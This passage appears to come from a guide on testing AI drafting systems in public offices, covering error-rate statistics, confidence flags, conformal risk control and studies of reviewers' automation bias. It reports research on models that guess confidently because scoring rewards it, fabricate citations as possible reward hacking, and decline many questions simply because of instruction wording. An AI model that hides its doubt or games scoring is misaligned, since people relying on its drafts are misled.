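Different claims can also resemble one another. Suppose an agency takes ten claims from each of 30 local offices, and claims from the same office tend to raise the same issues. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 300 claims provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and finding no errors supports a limit of about 3.7%. This limit is approximate, but much more accurate than the 1% that would apply if all 300 claims were independent. ρ can be even higher if the model misapplies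 a rule.

Updates also weaken the evidence, because the 299 clean cases are evidence only about the version the agency tested. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow. The agency can keep its files and answer key and have the new version draft the same cases, which takes much less work than starting over.

However, the reused cases gradually become less useful. If staff adjust the prompt after every failure until the system passes, they will have fitted the system to those particular claims, and its success on them will no longer give a reliable estimate of *q*. The agency should reserve some unused cases for the final test of each version.

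### What testing cannot show

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the limits of this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered software such as aircraft flight controls, for which engineers had set a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing alone that software meets this target would take on the order of a billion hours without failure, or more than 100,000 years.

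Their argument doesn't depend on a particular confidence level. Suppose a program has run for some time without failing, and nobody had good grounds beforehand to expect any particular failure rate. The chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. The same holds for drafts. If every value of *q* seemed equally likely before the test, the chance after *n* clean cases that the next *n* are all clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). So after 352 clean drafts, the chance that the next 352 are all clean is about one half.

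Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence could not justify confidence at such extreme levels either. They considered good development practice, experience with similar products that had worked, and proofs that parts of the program were correct. Experience with similar products, for example, supports a claim of extreme reliability only if those products were themselves extremely reliable, which nobody had been able to show. Someone who already has strong reasons to trust a system needs fewer tests, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons, which also need to be checked.

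Most offices have more modest targets. An agency with 10,000 claims a year can test whether *q* is below 1%, and with considerable effort whether it is below 0.1%. Testing alone is not enough for rare disasters and very large systems. If a tax authority makes ten million decisions a year and will tolerate ten ruinous errors, it needs an error rate of one in a million. To demonstrate that rate, it would have to check about three million cases without finding a ruinous error. The authority would have to limit the damage from each error by other means, such as a delay before any irreversible step.

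## Testing whether the system flags its own errors

An office can use a fairly weak model if the system reliably marks the drafts that are likely to be wrong. The flag rate *f* measures how reliably it does this. To measure *f*, the office can take the drafts that graders found to be wrong in its accuracy test and count how many of them the system flagged.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the system flags 200. If the flagged drafts include 35 of the wrong ones, *f* is 70%. The other 800 drafts contain 15 errors, so their error rate is 1.9%, down from 5%. If the flagged drafts include only 10 of the wrong ones, *f* is 20%. The other 800 then contain 40 errors, so their error rate is still 5%, the same as it would be on average if the system flagged 200 drafts at random.

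A flag rate means little unless it is reported with the share of all drafts that carry a flag. A system that ends every draft with "please verify this with a professional" has a flag rate of 100%, but the warning doesn't help staff choose which files to check.

Flags also take up staff time. If an officer needs half an hour to decide a flagged case from the evidence, 200 flags take 100 hours. If those flags contain 35 errors, that is just under three hours for each error found. If they contain only 10, it is ten hours. In Lijo's example, an escaped error took ten hours to put right, so flags containing 10 errors would save only about as much time as they take. Officers also make mistakes, and if they get 3% of the flagged cases wrong, they add six wrong decisions.

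### Measuring the flag rate

The office has to define what counts as a flag before the test, because drafts often contain mild hedges such as "sales may vary". If graders decide afterwards which hedges count, they will tend to count the ones in wrong drafts.

When the system declines to answer, there is no draft to grade. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked each question again with an instruction never to decline, to see what the model would have answered. This method is imperfect because a model's answer can change with the instructions.

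The estimate of *f* uses only the wrong drafts, so it is much less precise than an estimate based on every file in the test. In the bank's test of 400 loan files, 12 drafts reached a wrong conclusion. If the system flagged nine of them, *f* would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 95%. The bank would need about 70 wrong drafts, and so about 2,400 files, to estimate *f* to within about ten percentage points. It could test fewer files by adding extra hard ones, as long as it weights the results.

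### Sources of a doubt signal

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its conclusion is to be right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the stated confidence of ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%. Even for the best-calibrated model, stated confidence and accuracy differed by 47 percentage points on average. The gap may well be smaller on most office work, which is far easier than the exam.

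Another signal comes from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability. These probabilities measure how predictable the words are, so a low one can indicate doubt, but it can also mean that there are many ways to phrase the right answer. High probabilities on wrong conclusions are a worse problem for detecting reasoning errors. Once a draft contains an inflated estimate of the toy shop's yearly sales, "lend" may be a very probable next word. Some vendors also don't give customers access to these probabilities.

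A variation is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports mixed results with small models. On a set of school science questions, one model's error rate was 32% in the half of its answers that this self-check ranked highest, compared with 46% in the half that average token probability ranked highest. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, the self-check did worse than adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens.

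An office can also run the same case more than once and flag any disagreement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of them from OpenAI, tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system withheld the answer if they didn't. The published scores imply these results, as shares of all questions:

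| Model | Wrong answers, before and after the check | Right answers, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28%, 9% | 71%, 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44%, 14% | 49%, 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47%, 15% | 49%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30%, 20% | 37%, 34% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models, but only a third of Claude's. Claude declined about a third of the questions even without the check, so its remaining wrong answers may have been ones it gave more consistently.

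Finally, the model can decline to answer. Staff can easily act on this, but how often the model declines depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Moon told small open models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75%, and they declined 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. So a system that declines often may not be declining the right cases.

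### When the model repeats the same wrong inference

The two-run check works best on isolated facts, because a model that doesn't know a date may invent a different one each time. But an unsuitable method can give the same wrong result every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one.

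Suppose a model multiplies the toy shop's Christmas sales by six in every run. The runs agree, so the check raises no flag. The model may also state high confidence, give its conclusion a high probability and answer rather than decline. All four signals come from the same model, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the draft and the assessment of it. Running the case fifty times would not expose the error. A different model or a calculation in ordinary software is more likely to, provided that it isn't based on the same misunderstanding.

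The office can measure how serious this problem is by running each case with a wrong draft several more times and reporting *f* separately for errors that appear in every run. The overall flag rate could be 70% even if the rate for these errors is close to zero, and these are also the ones that affect the same claimants repeatedly.

### Why calibration is not enough

A system that states 95% confidence on every draft and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help staff choose which drafts to check. If the office flags drafts below 90% confidence, it flags none, and if it raises the threshold to 96%, it flags all of them.

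To flag errors, the office needs confidence scores that discriminate between right and wrong drafts. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses to assess confidence scores. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right draft has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1, and the system that always states 95% gets 0.5.

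A badly calibrated system can still discriminate perfectly between right and wrong drafts. Suppose a system states 99% confidence in every right draft and 97% in every wrong one. It is far too confident about the wrong drafts, but a threshold of 98% flags all of them and no right ones. The office can correct the stated percentages using its own test results, but no correction can make a score that is the same for every draft useful for finding errors. A vendor's calibration figure is therefore not evidence of a good flag rate. Calibration and discrimination diverged in recent models on one of Rabanser and colleagues' benchmarks.

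### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and declines to answer the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

To see how the two are related, the office sorts its test drafts by confidence, withholds the least confident ones and calculates the error rate of the rest. It then withholds more and repeats the calculation. The resulting points form the risk–coverage curve. With invented numbers for the 1,000 drafts, the results might look like this:

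| Drafts withheld | Coverage | Errors among accepted drafts | Selective risk | Staff time at 30 minutes per withheld draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 0 hours |
| 100 | 90% | 27 | 3.0% | 50 hours |
| 200 | 80% | 15 | 1.9% | 100 hours |
| 400 | 60% | 9 | 1.5% | 200 hours |
| 600 | 40% | 6 | 1.5% | 300 hours |

Selective risk falls quickly at first and then levels off at 1.5%, whereas a useless signal would leave it at 5% in every row. It levels off because the model's confidence is as high on the remaining errors as on its right answers. If those errors come from a misunderstood rule, a stricter threshold won't remove them.

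Deciding the second hundred flagged cases by hand takes 50 hours and finds 12 errors, or about four hours per error. The next two hundred take 100 hours and yield six errors, or nearly 17 hours per error. If the office loses ten hours to each escaped error and nobody checks the accepted drafts, it should stop near 200 flags. In general, the office should withhold a draft if its chance of being wrong is greater than the hours needed to decide the case by hand divided by the hours lost to an escaped error. Here that threshold is 0.5/10, or 5%. Calibration does matter for this rule, because it requires probabilities that match actual error rates.

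Selective risk is the share of released drafts that are wrong, while the escape rate counts the same errors as a share of all drafts. With 200 drafts withheld, selective risk is 15/800, or 1.9%, and the escape rate before any review is 15/1,000, or 1.5%. If officers decide the withheld cases correctly, the escape rate keeps falling as they take on more, even where the signal no longer works. A supplier could then claim credit for an improvement that the officers made.

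Even with a perfect signal, the system must withhold at least (*q* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) of all drafts to lower the error rate among accepted drafts from *q* to *r* (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026). Lowering it from 5% to 2% means withholding at least 31 of the 1,000 drafts, but with the signal in the example, the system must withhold nearly 200.

Some tests summarise the whole curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. An approver will find it more useful to compare systems at the coverage the office can work with, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends for methods that each settle at a different coverage. If one system answers 95% of cases and another answers 60%, the second may have a lower error rate only because it skipped more hard cases.

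### What conformal risk control guarantees

A threshold chosen from test results may have done well on them by luck. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that accounts for this. The office takes *n* past cases with known answers and records the system's confidence in each draft and whether the draft was wrong. It also sets a limit α on the share of all cases in which the system accepts a wrong draft. This share is *q*(1 − *f*), the escape rate before anyone reviews the drafts.

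For each possible threshold, the office counts the wrong drafts that the system would accept, *k*. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 2%, the system may accept at most 19 wrong drafts. At the same limit, no threshold meets the condition with fewer than 49 cases, and people have to decide every case.

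The method works even if the confidence scores are poor, but then it sends many more cases to people. If the scores contain no information and the model errs in 5% of drafts, the office would have to withhold about 60% of all drafts to meet the 2% limit.

The guarantee holds on average, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains. If many offices each set a threshold from their own random sample, their average rate of accepted errors would be at most 2%, but the rate in any one office could be 3%. An approver who wants confidence in one threshold should test it on fresh cases. If that test found 19 accepted errors in 1,000 cases, the approver could be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 2.8%.

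The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same mix as the calibration cases. Suppose the lender's model, which gets every toy shop wrong, is confident about them and makes no other errors. When the lender calibrates in spring, the system accepts errors in 2% of cases and meets the limit. In September, more toy shops apply, and accepted errors rise to 10%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* proves that the expected error rate can exceed the limit by at most the difference between the two mixes. Here that difference is 8 percentage points, so the lender's system has reached the maximum.

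*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports that when a threshold set on one dataset was applied to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Those datasets probably differed more than one month's loan applications differ from the next, but a new benefit rule or a recession could change an office's cases just as much. The office should recalibrate the threshold after such a change and, if it has enough cases, set a separate threshold for each important group.

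### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers unintentionally reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers train and select models partly on such scores, so models that guess have an advantage.

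In an example from their 2026 article, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions, but o4-mini got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question, then give 1 point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, so a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points if it answers. This is positive only if *p* is above 75%, so a less confident model should say "I don't know".

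*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that errors of this kind are inherent in how the models work. It argues that a model has no access to the world and cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer, so better incentives would change only its surface behaviour. Kalai and colleagues agree in part, since they show that the first stage of training produces errors even if the training text contains none, but they hold that a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports their view, because GPT-4o's confidence predicted both its errors and its decisions to decline. The two-run check also removed many wrong answers without any outside information. But the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* is stronger for repeated reasoning errors, because a model that misunderstands a rule may have no doubt to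 report, even if a benchmark rewards reporting it.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. The difference matters to a buyer because, if the main cause is ignorance, a model trained with better incentives will hand back many more cases without solving any more of them.

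Wei Xing, quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, objects on commercial grounds that consumers want confident answers and that working out when to abstain makes a model more expensive to run. He accepts that the expense may be worthwhile in critical business operations, where errors cost more. A hospital or benefits agency is in that position, but it may have to buy a model designed mainly for consumers.

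*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining during training can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model for only one confidence threshold. An office where errors do more harm than the developer assumed would need a stricter threshold.

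### How often current models admit doubt

Telling a model that errors will be heavily penalized often has little effect. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, gave models one point for a right answer, zero for declining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should decline unless it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, including on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong.

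Wang and colleagues then used a fixed rule to decide when each model should answer, based on its stated confidence and the penalty. Under high penalties on the same exam, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where declining every question scores zero. So the stated confidence contained some useful information that the models hadn't used, and an office should therefore let ordinary software apply the threshold. But all ten scores were still below zero, worse than declining every question.

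Moon found similar results with small open models. Once the instructions included the option to reply "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share they declined by less than one percentage point. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored better by declining everything.

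Flag rates also vary by subject, so a rate measured in one field is a poor guide to another. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions. None declined any question, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. GPT-4o declined 5% of graduate-level science questions with no penalty and 21% with the highest penalty.

Models from different developers can differ widely. The research firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. According to the website Live in the Future, the rate in spring 2026 was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures correspond roughly to flag rates of 14%, 50% and 64%. However, the test uses knowledge questions, and declining to answer those is easier than noticing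 a flaw in one's own argument.

There is much less evidence on whether models flag errors in their own reasoning. The consultancy AlixPartners claims in *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 checks its own logic and tells the user about gaps, while making about as many errors as before. If so, *f* is higher and *q* is unchanged, which would suit an office with enough staff to handle the flags. AlixPartners gives no figures, so an office would have to test the claim on drafts in which experts have already found reasoning errors.

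## Testing whether human reviewers catch the errors

If a wrong draft carries no flag, only the reviewer can stop it. In several experiments, mostly with doctors, researchers have measured something close to the catch rate *d* by giving people AI advice that was sometimes wrong and recording how they responded. The results range from about 20% to 60%, so an assumed catch rate of 90% looks implausible, but an office has to test its own reviewers to get a figure it can use.

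### Doctors trained to be critical

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

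Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six patients, although the flawed advice was wrong for only three. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

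Even that figure is not quite a catch rate, because the physicians could ignore the model. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of them consulted it. The rest could not be misled by advice they never read, but an officer who receives a draft with every file does not have that protection.

Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable after training, but since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the effect.

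### Two measures of reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's own errors instead of planted ones. They had 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

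Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues used two measures, from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, to separate useful reliance on the AI from harmful reliance:

- relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right;
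- relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the physician kept their own answer, out of those where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. The physicians scored 64.3% on AI reliance (110 of 171 cases) and 64.6% on self-reliance (31 of 48).

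The self-reliance rate of 64.6% overstates the catch rate because it leaves out cases in which the physician's initial answer was also wrong. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The measure leaves out 44 of these, none of which ended with the right answer. Across all 92, the physicians reached the right answer in 31, a catch rate of 34%.

If reviewers who would have been wrong alone never correct a wrong draft, then

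*d* = *a* × *s*

where *a* is the share of wrong drafts on which the reviewer would have been right alone, and *s* is relative self-reliance. Here *a* was 48/92, or 52%, and *s* was 64.6%. Even if the physicians had never given up a right answer, they would have caught only 52% of the AI's errors. An office that tells its reviewers to trust their own judgement can raise *s*, but to raise *a* it needs reviewers who know more. The formula is a little pessimistic for office work, because an officer who could not have decided a case alone may still spot a wrong sum in the draft.

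The AI's advice had been right in 67 of the 128 final decisions that were wrong, more than half. In 61 of those 67, the physician kept a wrong answer, and in the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that the AI had agreed with. The AI alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help. The escape rate *e* doesn't cover any of these 67 decisions, so an office that measured only *e* would miss them.

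### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Whether physicians kept an initially correct answer when the AI was wrong depended heavily on how they judged the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to them to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to.

It was reasonable to pay attention to citations, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought that at least one citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Physicians who had been wrong also switched to a correct AI answer more often if a citation seemed to support it (77% against 34%). But relying on citations doesn't protect against wrong answers that the citations seem to support, and these include the errors that are hardest to catch.

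A passage can be true and concern the right disease but still not establish the conclusion. Similarly, if the toy shop's estimated yearly sales were linked to the page with its November and December figures, a bank officer could confirm that those figures are real and might take that as confirmation of the estimate.

The evidence for this effect comes from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 is 17% to 53%, although even its upper end is well below the interval for the 23 of 25. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some who had already begun to doubt themselves may have judged the passages more generously, which would make the rating partly a result of their change of mind rather than its cause.

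### How much experience helps

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on AI and clinical reasoning, including an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories using what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made up the system's suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the test were wrong.

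| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly a catch rate, and it is below one half even for the most experienced group. However, the two columns cover different mammograms, so harder cases may explain some of the fall. Choosing between neighbouring categories can also be a matter of judgement, and a radiologist torn between two may reasonably let a second opinion decide.

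Experience protected readers much better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, one or two who were unusually resistant to wrong advice could explain the difference from the mammogram experiment. An office that relies on senior staff to resist wrong advice should still include them in its test.

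Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also found that more experienced people relied less on the AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and, two weeks later, with AI estimates. The experts abandoned correct estimates because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

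The 7% rate depends on which decisions are counted in the denominator, so it may be less mild than it seems beside the mammogram results. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, wrong advice led physicians to abandon a right answer 17 times. This was 2% of all their decisions, but 35% of those in which they started with the right answer and received wrong advice. An approver who reads that "automation bias occurred in 2% of cases" should ask how often the advice was wrong.

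### Does written reasoning help?

Reviewers of an office draft can read its reasons as well as its conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the explanation matters. They gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

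Only the step-by-step group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI, by 12.2 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their own figures offer limited support for this:

| Format | Model's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 25% to 31% |
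| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a plain answer. The model was right more often in the step-by-step format. The format's advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for that difference, but it was no longer significant when they compared only cases in which the model did equally well in every format. That comparison excluded many cases, so it may have had too few left to detect a real benefit.

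The list did badly, even though it might be expected to remind a doctor of other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can give the impression that nothing is missing.

Radiologists agreed with correct diagnoses in the step-by-step format 90.8% of the time when the explanation was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. They may have reached those diagnoses from the scans, but the faulty explanations evidently didn't make them less likely to agree. A bank can't expect its reviewers to report unsound reasoning behind right answers unless it separately asks them to.

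These percentages also aren't catch rates, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The 70% who didn't follow the wrong step-by-step advice is therefore an upper limit for *d*. Only four of the 20 cases had a wrong diagnosis in that format.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people who check an AI's evaluations. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted.

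The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that Dong and colleagues counted as valid, and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. At the level of disagreement that counted as a catch, the experts missed more than half of the errors, even though Dong and colleagues report a seemingly respectable area under the ROC curve of 0.77.

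The experts rarely changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of the instances where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of those where it was correct. This was mostly harmless here because they had scored the videos before seeing the AI's opinion, so a score they left unchanged couldn't have been copied from it. But in an office where the officer starts from the AI's draft, an officer who has doubts and signs anyway lets the error through. A test of reviewers should therefore count corrected decisions rather than expressions of doubt.

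The right score for a teaching video is also less certain than the right decision on most benefit claims. The experts' scores agreed only moderately, and a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided the reference scores.

### A trial in working hospitals

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied real consultations at two hospitals in western China, where 2,069 patients each saw one of 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history and one to three possible diagnoses. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot on their own were 28.7% shorter than consultations with patients who had not used it.

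Tao and colleagues then checked whether the specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes on patients who had used the chatbot from the notes on those who hadn't, and the researchers take this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt its conclusions.

The trial is weak evidence that the specialists would catch errors. The researchers planted no errors, and they showed the report on the patient's phone so that specialists couldn't copy it into their notes. If the chatbot was usually right, specialists who followed it would write much the same notes as those who worked alone. The few patients with a wrong report would hardly affect an overall comparison. So the trial shows that such a tool can save time without visibly changing the notes, but it doesn't provide a value for *d*.

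### Errors were far commoner than in practice

In all the experiments that measured responses to wrong advice, the advice was wrong much more often than an office would tolerate:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in Pakistan, group with flawed advice | 50% | Planted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Simulated |
| Dong and colleagues | At least 28% | Mostly planted |
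| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35% | The model's own |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | The model's own |

In the agency from the earlier example, about 2% of the unflagged drafts that reach reviewers are wrong. A reviewer who has read fifty sound drafts in a row may stop looking for errors, which is less likely when every third draft contains one.

People who search images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

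A 2013 experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe shows the same rare-target effect in professionals. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When some of these radiologists read the cases again in a set where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

When something is rare, people seem to stop searching for it sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that an AI tool which sorts scans by risk may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing, because their reading list then contains more cancers than usual. In an office, flags can instead make errors rarer among the drafts that reviewers see. If the system withholds most of its wrong drafts, reviewers may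 catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. A better flag rate could therefore lower the catch rate, although the two are separate numbers in the formula for *e*.

People also trust a tool less when it makes more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

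Both effects suggest that the published catch rates are too high for ordinary work, but other features of the experiments could make them too low. In the Pakistan experiment, the patients were fictitious, so nobody would suffer from a wrong diagnosis. The physicians also couldn't examine the patients or order tests, whereas an officer with a real claim can telephone the claimant. Small samples add to the uncertainty, and Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large the effects are. Nobody knows how large the rare-target effect is for reasoning errors, because searching a picture may differ from following an argument.

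### Placing seeded errors in ordinary work

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the software identifies it as a test and removes the picture so that the screener can check the real bag. If the screener misses it, the software records the miss. Nobody is put in danger by a miss because the weapon isn't real.

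An office can do the same with seeded errors, which are known errors placed on purpose among ordinary cases. The best source is the accuracy test, in which experts have already found wrong drafts and explained the mistakes. A test coordinator can recreate one of these errors in another file. For example, if the model ignored seasonal sales in a toy shop's application, it might also ignore them in an ice-cream stall's. Some seeded drafts should contain omissions, since reviewers may be much worse at noticing a missing tax debt than a wrong figure.

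The coordinator should have the model write the whole draft from the faulty assumption. If the coordinator instead changes one number in a finished draft, the other paragraphs will still support the original conclusion, and a reviewer may notice the inconsistency without noticing the error. A second expert should then confirm that following the draft would lead to a wrong decision. The coordinator should also run each draft through the system's flagging process and exclude any that are flagged, because *d* covers only unflagged drafts.

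The seeded drafts go into the normal queue at a low rate, perhaps one in a hundred. If 2% of unflagged drafts are already wrong, this raises the share of wrong drafts to about 3%. A rate of one in ten would raise it to about 12% and recreate the problem with the experiments. Reviewers should work at their usual pace and caseload.

Staff should know that the office tests reviewers with planted errors, both out of fairness and because someone will eventually find out. They shouldn't know which drafts contain the errors or when the test takes place. The office should also promise not to discipline anyone for missing an error. Otherwise, fear of the test may lead reviewers to reject anything doubtful, and the results won't show how they normally review. Airport screeners learn their results immediately, which is good for training, but an office that doesn't want feedback to affect the measurement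 should share results only after the test is over.

In an office, a seeded error can do real harm if the office sends out the resulting payment or letter. The safest method is to use copies of closed cases with the names and dates changed, though the copies have to look live in the case system. If the coordinator uses live cases instead, the software should block the payment or letter until someone has replaced the seeded draft with the correct one and a reviewer has decided the case again. This block is safer than a reminder to intervene. Urgent cases should stay out of the test, because even a short delay could hurt the claimant.

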